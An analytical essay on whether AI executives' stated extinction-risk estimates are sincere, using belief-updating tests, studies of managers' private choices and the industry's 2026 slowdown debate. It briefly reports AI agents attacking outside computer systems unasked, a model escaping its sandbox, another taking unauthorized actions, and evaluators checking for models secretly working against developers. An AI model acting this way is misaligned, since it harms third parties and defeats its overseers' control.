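The equality holds on average, so a single series can depart from it by chance. A rational person who puts the risk at 10 percent can have up to a 40 percent chance of moving to 25 percent, if she would otherwise learn that there is no danger (0.4 × 25 = 10). From 25 percent, she can have up to an 83 percent chance of returning to 10 percent, if she would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. A rational person can therefore have up to about a one in three chance of going through the whole series.

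Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious. For a single series that starts at 10 percent, a rational person's movement has less than a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 1.64. The executive's movement is 0.045, and she would have to swing between 10 and 25 percent more than 70 times to reach that limit. The limit is deliberately cautious, and the test is stronger when researchers combine many people's series. But for the combined test they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 67 executives who each moved as much as she did.

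Altman's change is larger, but it also passes the test. Suppose he really thought in 2015 that the risk was 50 percent, and that "very low" now means 2 percent. His movement is 0.48², or about 0.23, and his uncertainty has fallen by exactly the same amount. Any single move from 50 percent passes, whatever caused it.

Even a clear failure wouldn't show that money was the cause. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed estimates from over three thousand forecasters for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, even though the forecasters weren't running companies that depended on the answers. Random errors in how people report their beliefs also add movement, and Amodei's and Musk's loose wording might do the same.

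The test also cannot clear anyone, because it only checks whether a person's changes of mind fit together. Someone who never looks at some piece of evidence can still pass. An executive who refused to open any of her company's safety reports might pass easily.

Augenblick and Rabin mention that a different test, for drift toward one particular value, would probably detect motivated beliefs better. That test requires knowing which value the person would like to be true, which is disputed for the head of an AI company. Low risk reassures customers and regulators, but according to Serazio, high risk makes the product seem powerful.

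### People who have less to gain

A better check is whether people who don't run AI companies, such as Hinton, Bengio and Christiano, changed their minds at the same time. New evidence about the technology should affect their views too, but the share price of a chief executive's company shouldn't.

| Person | Around 2023 | September and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google to warn the public; "between 10% and 50%" | 10 to 20 percent |
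| Bengio | Turned to activism about the danger | Urged safety-minded researchers to leave frontier companies |
| Christiano | 46 percent for an irreversibly bad future | "Meaningful risk" of losing control very soon |
| Amodei | 10 to 25 percent | Companies must slow down |
| Altman | Signed the extinction statement, then played extinction down | Development should be slower |

For 2023, the comparison supports Amodei. Alexander writes that Hinton and Bengio both began warning about the danger that year, soon after ChatGPT showed how capable AI had become. Amodei gave his first widely quoted percentages a few months later. Three people with very different interests became more vocal about the same danger at about the same time, as one would expect if the evidence had changed.

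It is less favorable to Altman, who sounded less worried that autumn than he had in 2015. He could reply that he started with a much higher estimate of the risk than Hinton or Bengio, and that language models had turned out to be more benign than the machines he had imagined. That would be a legitimate reason to worry less. But Hinton and Bengio saw the same models and became more worried, so Altman would need to explain why he read the evidence differently.

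The comparison is more mixed for 2026. On September 10, two days before Amodei published his essay, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano already thought the overall risk was high, so the new part was how soon it might come. Hinton's latest public estimate, which Axios gives as 10 to 20 percent, has not risen, but he adjusts it for other people's opinions, so his own view could have changed. Bengio's letter is little help because he had already been campaigning for three years.

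The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that Christiano would issue such a warning that month if the evidence had become worse, and a 30 percent chance if it hadn't. The ratio is then two to one, so an observer who thought it equally likely that new evidence or new incentives had changed Amodei's statements should now think there is about a 67 percent chance that it was new evidence.

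That calculation treats Christiano as an independent witness, but he is only partly independent. He worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and has known him for at least a decade, so they may have persuaded each other. He also joined OpenAI's board that month, but this gave him no obvious reason to help Anthropic, a competitor, sell shares.

### Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind

Someone whose estimate has honestly changed should be able to say what they learned. In his September essay, Amodei cites two developments. He says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

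Both are specific and recent. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the worst one had been its own, so he wasn't simply criticizing a competitor. ABC7 San Francisco confirms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents by early August. His claim about speed is harder for outsiders to check, because the best evidence is inside the companies.

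Evidence should change a person's mind only to the extent that it surprises her. Altman wrote in 2015 that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", and Yudkowsky argued for a similar possibility at the 2013 meeting. Seeing AI speed up its own development in 2026 should have changed Amodei's estimate very little if he had fully expected it, and more if he had thought it would come later or more gradually. A forecast from before the summer would help an observer tell which he had expected.

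But the two reasons may not have changed Amodei's estimate of the overall risk. He says his view of what companies should do has changed. He could have thought the risk was 25 percent throughout and still had good reason to oppose a pause in 2023 and support a slowdown now, because he thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. In Bostrom's model, too, the case for waiting depends on how quickly research lowers the risk. An observer who read the essay as evidence that Amodei's p(doom) had risen could therefore be wrong even if everything in it is sincere.

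In the essay, Amodei also worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That wouldn't be a catastrophe in the strict sense, and because he says "could", he might be right even if no such attack happens. Still, evaluators can test models for the relevant abilities by September 2027 and see whether he was roughly right, which they can't do with his 25 percent estimate.

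### A market leader with shares to sell

The obvious alternative is that Amodei called for a slowdown because it would help Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made this case five days after the essay appeared. Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit the company. For example, governments would require rivals to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has.

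Karpf writes that Amodei believes what he is saying, though he won't say the same of Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This inference about Amodei's priorities fails if Amodei believes that a strong Anthropic lowers the risk, as Maya believes of her own firm.

Karpf's stronger argument is that companies might give up little under the proposals. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead for longer. Amodei says that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporting such a plan is therefore weak evidence of fear, though the plan may be good and may be the only kind rivals would accept.

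Karpf also doubts that giving outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic promised, would be much of a check. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as its employees to eventually apply for jobs there. If evaluators are paid as much as employees, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. Bank supervisors also work inside the institutions they watch, but Karpf says this works only because governments require it. Amodei partly agrees, since he asked governments to require the same access at the other frontier companies.

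Some facts fit poorly with the idea that slowing down simply serves the leader. Altman and Musk responded favorably to the proposal, according to Karpf, although their companies were behind. They may have hoped to catch up or to keep out newcomers, and welcoming a proposal commits a company to little. A slowdown that delayed Anthropic's next product could also make it harder for the company to pay for its computing power. Observers disagreed about whether talk of extinction helped the share sale. Axios reports that people widely described Hubinger's post, which appeared days before the essay, as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing".

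The timing fits both explanations, because the faster progress, the incident and the preparations for the share sale all came in the summer of 2026. A third possibility is that Amodei was responding to public pressure. He published his essay within days of Coxon's resignation, when Anthropic was under intense pressure to respond.

Private records could help. If Amodei had written to colleagues in July or August that the companies needed to slow down, the uproar in September couldn't have been the cause, although the share sale still could have been. Coxon's report of executives' private fears doesn't settle the matter, because he named nobody. Amodei's later conduct could also help. If he wanted a slowdown mainly to sell shares, he should lose interest in it after the sale, even if AI keeps advancing just as fast.

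## Studies that separated managers' beliefs from their incentives

Economists have tried to work out what managers in other industries privately believed. In the most convincing studies, they examined what managers did with their own money or compared managers' predictions with what happened. These studies cover beliefs about share prices and housing, which are much easier to study than beliefs about extinction.

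### Options that chief executives kept

Malmendier and Tate (2004) examined whether some chief executives overrate their own companies in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*. They used yearly records of the shares and stock options held by the heads of 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994.

An option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive can buy at $30 and the shares trade at $51. He can use the option, sell the share and put the $21 profit into an index fund. If he waits and the price falls to $30, he gets nothing. An outside investor could protect herself against that fall, but firms forbid their chief executives to bet against the company's shares. His job also depends on the company, so he already bears too much of its risk and should normally use the option early.

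Malmendier and Tate calculated that a reasonably cautious chief executive with two thirds of his wealth in the company should use at least some of an option by its fifth year if the shares have risen 67 percent above the option price. Of the 113 chief executives who had such options at least twice, 58 repeatedly kept them. By a stricter measure, 85 of 661 kept an option until its last year. A third measure was whether chief executives kept buying more of their company's shares.

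The inference works because the choice is private and the goal is fairly clear. A chief executive may praise his company to please investors, but he gains nothing by losing his own money. In *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions* (Stanford Graduate School of Business), Malmendier says that boasting to the media or investors "could all be show".

Malmendier and Tate tested reasons other than optimism for keeping an option. If these chief executives had inside information, they should have profited by waiting. Waiting beat cashing in and buying the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only 46 percent of the time. Delaying taxes could explain why executives keep options, but not why they buy more shares. A taste for risk could explain some of the delay, but these executives would have to actively seek risk to keep buying.

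Chief executives who repeatedly kept their options might also have been signaling confidence to investors. A successful signal should make it easier to raise money, so investment should depend less on the company's cash flow. Instead, Malmendier and Tate found that for each extra dollar of cash flow, investment rose by about 23 cents more at these executives' firms than at comparable firms. This fits their theory that overconfident chief executives think the market undervalues their shares, so they are reluctant to sell new ones and invest most freely when they have cash.

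The case is strong because each rival explanation fails for a different reason. But the correlation between repeatedly keeping options and buying more shares was only 0.06, so the two measures may not capture the same trait.

### Bankers' own homes

After the American housing crash of 2007 to 2009, many people suspected that bankers had known it was coming and kept selling mortgage investments for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the bankers' own houses. Bonuses might reward bankers for packaging bad mortgages, but not for losing money on their own homes.

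"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property deals of 400 midlevel managers who worked on packaging mortgages into securities, most of them drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. It did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers outside real estate. If the mortgage managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

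They did neither. In 2005 they bought 12.1 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. They bought especially heavily in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Over the whole decade, their buying and selling cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did, measured against keeping the homes they had in 2000. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who bought such securities for investors.

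The comparison groups make this study persuasive. Mortgage managers received large bonuses during the boom, which could explain why they bought houses, but the stock analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes rose too. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers had bought cautiously relative to their incomes, or shifted risk to lenders by making smaller down payments, and found little sign of either. They couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, such as shorting homebuilders' shares.

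Some people who created mortgage investments called them garbage in emails that came out in lawsuits. These emails can be consistent with the earlier evidence, even though they seem to contradict it, because a trader may know that one product is bad and still expect house prices in general to rise. Similarly, an email from an AI company calling a particular model unsafe would be poor evidence that its author expected a catastrophe.

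The managers' home purchases suggest that they were not knowingly selling into a crash, but Cheng and colleagues can't say why the managers failed to see it coming. The evidence may have been too weak, or the managers' job incentives may have helped to make them optimistic, just as people's roles biased their beliefs in the mock lawsuits and debates.

### Forecasts that someone could check

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied executives' statements about something that could soon be checked. In 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011, they asked finance chiefs to predict the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. The return should have landed between the two figures 80 percent of the time.

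In the surveys reported in "Managerial Miscalibration", financial executives gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the S&P 500's return over the next year. The actual return fell within that range only 36 percent of the time, and even in a calm period between 2003 and 2006, the figure was 59 percent. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while past returns since 1950 suggested a width of about 42.

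The study's crucial feature is an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It also helps that the question was about the whole market, which a finance chief has less reason to flatter than her own company. Only 5 to 8 percent of those invited replied to a typical survey, but Ben-David and colleagues found no evidence that overconfident people were more likely to reply.

They also considered whether the finance chiefs were just bad with numbers. In one survey, they asked the chiefs to estimate, without a calculator, how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54 percent came within a year of it. Those who guessed badly didn't give noticeably narrower ranges than the others.

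In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual chief financial officers through 14,800 forecasts. After an outcome fell outside their forecast range, the executives widened their later ranges, but these were still far too narrow.

An executive can therefore give a sincere forecast and badly misjudge how precise it is. Finance chiefs who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies' projects, so an AI executive's record on questions with near deadlines, such as what models will be able to do next year, might help us judge how much confidence to place in her longer forecasts. These results don't show whether Amodei's 25 percent is too high or too low, since it isn't a range of the same kind.

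### Why investments say little about extinction

| Study | What made the inference work | A similar test for AI | Main obstacle for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmendier and Tate | A private choice with a known goal | Whether founders sell their shares | All shares become worthless |
| Cheng and colleagues | A private choice and comparison groups | Whether AI staff save less than similar engineers | Expecting to be rich also reduces saving |
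| Ben-David and colleagues | An outcome to check | Dated forecasts of AI abilities and accidents | Nobody can check afterward |

Suppose Helen has $100 to invest. She expects it to grow to $300 in AI shares or $150 in an index fund if all goes well. If humanity dies out, both investments are worth nothing. If she thinks the probability of extinction is *p*, the expected value is $300 × (1 − *p*) for the shares and $150 × (1 − *p*) for the fund. The shares are worth twice as much as the fund whether *p* is 1 percent or 25 percent.

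A founder who keeps all her shares may therefore be very optimistic about her company and still think there is a 25 percent chance of extinction. Her portfolio could reveal more about her beliefs about a disaster that left survivors, because AI shares would probably then fall further than others. But she might keep her shares out of loyalty, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes.

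### Saving and borrowing

The risk of extinction makes every investment less attractive relative to spending the money now, but it doesn't change which investment is best. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to interest rates. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them rich, because they will need the money less later. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

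In the simplest version, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, including any yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With impatience and growth both at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, the interest rate is 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the interest rate would be 31 percent. If growth stayed at 1 percent but everyone expected a 25 percent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over those years, *ρ* would rise by about 2.9 points and the interest rate would be 4.9 percent. With a 10 percent chance, the interest rate would be about 3 percent.

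Some evidence suggests that people respond to the risk of dying in this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected others to outlive them. Someone who cares about her children may save for them even if she expects to die early, but she would not have that reason to save if she expected them to die too.

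A belief in catastrophic risk could have only a small effect on one executive's saving. Suppose Helen has $100 to spend over this decade and the next, and each doubling of her spending in a decade benefits her equally. If she sees no danger, she spends $50 in each. If she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that humanity won't survive into the second decade, she spends about $57 in the first. She spends only about $7 more and doesn't borrow, whereas Caplan expects sincere pessimists to borrow heavily. If she instead sees no danger but is sure that her company will bring her another $100 in the second decade, she spends all $100 in the first.

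So an observer who saw an AI executive spending freely should suspect that she expects to be rich before suspecting that she expects to die. Some hopes about AI would make her save more. Chow and colleagues note that people may want to keep money for valuable new products. A cure for aging would be one, and it would also give them many more years to pay for. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which the share of AI workers each household controls depends on its wealth when AI arrives, which gives everyone another reason to build up wealth beforehand.

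### What interest rates have done

Market interest rates show how hard it is to infer beliefs even from the right kind of choice, though they reflect the beliefs of millions of savers and so can't show what Amodei thinks. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly mistaken.

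Rates have since risen. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the real yield on 30-year American government bonds at 3.05 percent in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced those bonds in 2010. This is close to what the formula gives for a 10 percent risk of extinction, but the match means little because other events also move real yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that they jumped after new American tariffs and after the war between the United States and Iran began. In Chow and colleagues' data, expected growth explains only a small part of the changes in interest rates.

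In a narrower test, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* found that long-term yields typically fell in the days around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect less growth. But yields would also fall if investors became less afraid of extinction or less certain about growth. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, that investors expected slightly more growth, which would make it easier for the government to pay its debts.

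### Internal forecasts and court records

An internal forecast is most useful as evidence if someone had to rely on it. Anthropic, for example, plans its computing purchases around a cautious demand scenario. If the company used a similar forecast of serious accidents to decide when to release models, that forecast would be much better evidence than an interview. A forecast that nobody used might be no better as evidence than a written p(doom) estimate.

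Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. In it, Altman already argued that someone would build AI anyway, so he didn't invent the argument later to defend his company. But he wanted support from Musk, who was rich and feared AI, so even in private he had a reason to choose his words.

In another exhibit, from September 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Altman "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that he couldn't tell what Altman wanted. He also asked whether building advanced AI was truly Altman's main motivation. Sutskever worked with Altman and heard what he said in private, but still faced the same problem as outside observers, so reading more of a company's emails may not be enough to solve it.

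In a third email, from December 2018, Musk put the chance that OpenAI would matter compared with Google at 0 percent, "not 1%", unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI then raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, so we can't tell whether he was wrong. The three emails are about motives, control and competition, and none includes its writer's estimate of how likely a catastrophe was.

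Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but the threat deters lies about facts better than lies about beliefs. Other witnesses or documents could contradict Murati's statement about a skipped safety review. If Helen swore that she put the risk at 25 percent when she really thought it was 5, a prosecutor could hardly prove she had lied. A lawyer would learn more by asking whether she had ever given her board a number, what it was, and which decision it changed.

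### Share sales, savings and staff surveys

American law requires the directors and top executives of a listed company to report their trades in its shares promptly. A sale alone is weak evidence of a founder's beliefs about extinction, since she may simply want to diversify. Her use of the money is better evidence. If she puts it into an index fund, she is still saving for a future in which she expects to be alive.

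Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but how soon they give it may depend on what they want it to do as well as on how much they fear extinction. Suppose a founder could donate $100 now or wait ten years for her shares to triple. Even with a 25 percent chance of extinction in the meantime, waiting gives $225 on average. A founder who wants to pay for malaria treatment could therefore put the risk at 25 percent and still wait. Delay would be harder to explain if she wanted her money to reduce the risk of extinction, because it would have to be spent before the danger arrived.

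Retirement savings would allow a test more like the one with bankers' homes. A researcher could compare how much staff at AI companies save with how much engineers of the same age and pay save elsewhere. Savings that an employer matches would be weak evidence of beliefs, because if the company adds 50 cents to each dollar, an employee who sees a 25 percent chance of never using the money can still expect about $1.13 back, before any investment gains. Unmatched savings would be better evidence, though the researcher would have to allow for AI employees who save less because they hope to get rich.

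Asking people directly in anonymous surveys would avoid that difficulty. But the 2024 survey that Alexander cites reached mostly academics, and Palisade Research interviewed only 12 insiders.

Employees who doubt that a survey is really anonymous could use a die. Each person rolls it in private, answers "yes" after a 1 or a 2 whatever she thinks, and otherwise says truthfully whether she puts the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. No single "yes" gives anyone away. If 60 percent say "yes" and *x* is the true share, then

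1/3 + (2/3) × *x* = 0.60

so *x* is 40 percent. The method needs hundreds of people, so it can't uncover the views of a handful of chief executives. But a researcher could ask a company's senior staff the same question openly and with the die. A large gap between the answers would show how far people near the top adjust what they say about the risk when others know who is speaking.

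## What a sincere 10 to 25 percent estimate predicts, and what the companies did in late 2026

The chief executives of AI companies are too few to study with an anonymous survey, but many of their decisions are public, and some are more likely under one explanation of their conduct than under another. For an executive who says the risk of catastrophe is 10 to 25 percent and keeps building, this table gives rough predictions of what else she would do under each of the five explanations.

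| Why she builds | Keeps building | Backs limits on her own firm | Slows alone at a cost | Says the same in private | Names conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She disbelieves the figure | Yes | If they hurt rivals more, or won't pass | Only for reputation | No, she is calmer | Vague or remote ones |
| She thinks her firm lowers the risk | Yes | Yes, if they bind rivals too | A little | Yes | Yes, such as rivals becoming more careful |
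| She thinks the gains are worth the risk | Yes | If the added safety is worth the wait | A little, if waiting helps | Yes | Yes, at a high level of risk |
| She deceives herself | Yes | In general, but seldom the ones on offer | Seldom | Mostly | Yes, but they shift as she nears them |
| She doesn't control the firm | Yes | Yes, eagerly | No | No, she is more worried | Yes, but she can't act on them |

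An executive who doesn't control her firm should welcome a law that slows it, because the law would impose a slowdown her board won't let her choose. One who thinks her firm lowers the risk can accept a short delay, but not one long enough for a careless rival to overtake the firm. One who deceives herself believes what she says, so she will usually say it in private too, though if her beliefs are fragmented she may say something different in a budget meeting.

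The "Keeps building" column has the same entry in every row because all five explanations make building practically certain. An observer who gave each explanation a 20 percent chance before learning that the executive keeps building would still give each 20 percent afterward. The argument from conduct relies on this column alone, but telling the explanations apart requires the other four.

### Updating on a delay

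Suppose Helen delays her next model at her company's expense while her rivals carry on. Call a leader sincere if she believes the 10 to 25 percent risk she states, and insincere if she thinks the risk is close to zero. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of sincere leaders in her position would delay, compared with 10 percent of insincere ones. Out of 100 leaders of each kind, 40 would delay, and 30 of those would be sincere. An observer who started at even odds should now be 75 percent confident that Helen is sincere.

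The result depends on the likelihood ratio, here three to one, and on what the observer thought beforehand:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 3 | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% | 98% |

A skeptic who starts with a 20 percent chance that Helen is sincere and accepts the likelihood ratio of three should still think she is probably insincere. People who agree on the strength of the evidence can therefore reach different conclusions about her because they started with different estimates.

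If she doesn't delay, the observer learns much less. On the same numbers, 70 percent of sincere leaders and 90 percent of insincere ones would carry on, so the observer's confidence in her sincerity falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

A second sacrifice with a likelihood ratio of three would raise the probability from 75 to 90 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. If Helen announces both on the same day to the same audience, she probably made both for the same reason, so the second adds little evidence.

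A delay also doesn't reveal how large her estimate is. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to put the risk at 25, 3 or 0.1 percent, and that her chance of delaying would be 30, 25 or 10 percent respectively. After she delays, the observer should give those three estimates probabilities of about 46, 38 and 15 percent. The observer then has reason to doubt that she puts the risk as low as 0.1 percent, but can hardly tell whether she puts it at 25 percent or 3 percent.

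### The pauses of the summer

Talk of slowing down began before Amodei's September essay. On July 30, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition urged Washington to back an international framework for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

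*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Anthropic then disclosed a similar pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them involving unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

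These pauses were probably expensive, but they are weak evidence of what anyone believes about extinction. A company whose models had just broken into other people's computers would want to stop that happening again even if its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was zero.

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI was asking for a slowdown while its own research sped up, which fits most rows of the table.

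### September 12 and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. It proposed three steps, but Anthropic would take only the first, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for others to act. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even the full plan was much milder than a pause.

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York, and the other three leaders endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" at 11 a.m. Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

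A short post takes almost no effort, and each one made it more awkward for the remaining leaders to stay silent. Berkowitz points out another reason to endorse the essay. The midterm elections were 51 days away, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI, and a voluntary slowdown might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Suppose 90 percent of sincere leaders and 80 percent of insincere ones would have endorsed the essay that day. An observer who started at even odds that a leader was sincere should move to 53 percent after seeing the endorsement.

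David Sacks replied late that night. He had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told the companies that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to what he thought they wanted in return, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. If they didn't slow down without these favors, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

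President Trump rejected the call the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. He accepted some regulation, without giving specifics, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

### Whether Sacks's test is a fair one

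Sacks's proposed test of sincerity, slowing down alone at a sacrifice, is one of the more informative columns of the table, but he drew too strong a conclusion from failure to pass it. An executive who sincerely thinks her firm makes catastrophe less likely has a good reason not to slow down much alone, and one who doesn't control her firm can't make it slow down. Amodei had also said in advance how far he was prepared to go. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead.

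The dispute about favors is harder to settle. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would therefore need government support. Since a cartel would need the same support, one way to distinguish useful coordination from a cartel is to ask whether the companies would accept rules that slowed them without excusing them from anything else.

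Trump's rejection also made a proposal for legislation weaker evidence of an executive's beliefs. Suppose a law would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and Amodei's support raises its chance of passing by 1 percentage point. His support then has an expected cost to the company of $100 million. If the president is certain to veto the law, that expected cost falls to zero. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident, so in September an executive could ask Congress for strict limits with little risk that they would become law. By the end of November that risk was higher because, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were building.

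### OpenAI's postponed share sale

In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of concerns about safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

One would expect this from someone who thinks he may have to stop and doesn't want new shareholders to prevent it. By that standard Altman, who calls the risk of extinction "very low", was more careful than Amodei, who has put the risk at 25 percent and took Anthropic public that autumn. But Anthropic's founders had kept voting control, so a listing was less of a threat to their freedom to stop.

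Altman also had ordinary reasons to wait. Ma recalls that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, after shares in Musk's SpaceX jumped at their debut and then tumbled. Markets were still volatile in September because of the war with Iran. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as in September and almost a fifth below the company's forecast. Altman may not have foreseen the stall in revenue when he gave the interview, but the earlier reasons alone make the postponement nearly worthless as evidence.

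According to Ma's article, Altman had told OpenAI's staff earlier that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, which is roughly what he told the public a few days later. This is slight evidence that he was sincere. It would be stronger if he had said it to only two or three colleagues, because a chief executive who addresses a whole company expects the press to hear about it.

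### What the others did next

Altman had also pledged to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements in detail. One of the organizations, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

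The agreements limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

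Altman hinted in September that companies might soon announce a pact, but that also proved difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October he took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that companies would find it very difficult to agree on how to pace AI. A leader who wanted a pact would have faced the same difficulty as one who had never wanted it and was content to see it prove hard.

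Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, was still promoting the kind of progress that Amodei wanted to limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on November 29 the company credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis may sincerely want a joint slowdown and see no point in holding back before there is one. He also works for Alphabet, so he is the executive least likely to be able to act on his fears.

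Musk's endorsement doesn't seem to have led to any public commitment by his company, now called SpaceXAI. He has said that AI is coming whether or not he takes part, so his inaction fits what he claims to believe, but it also fits someone who was glad to see a competitor slow down.

### Anthropic's filing and listing

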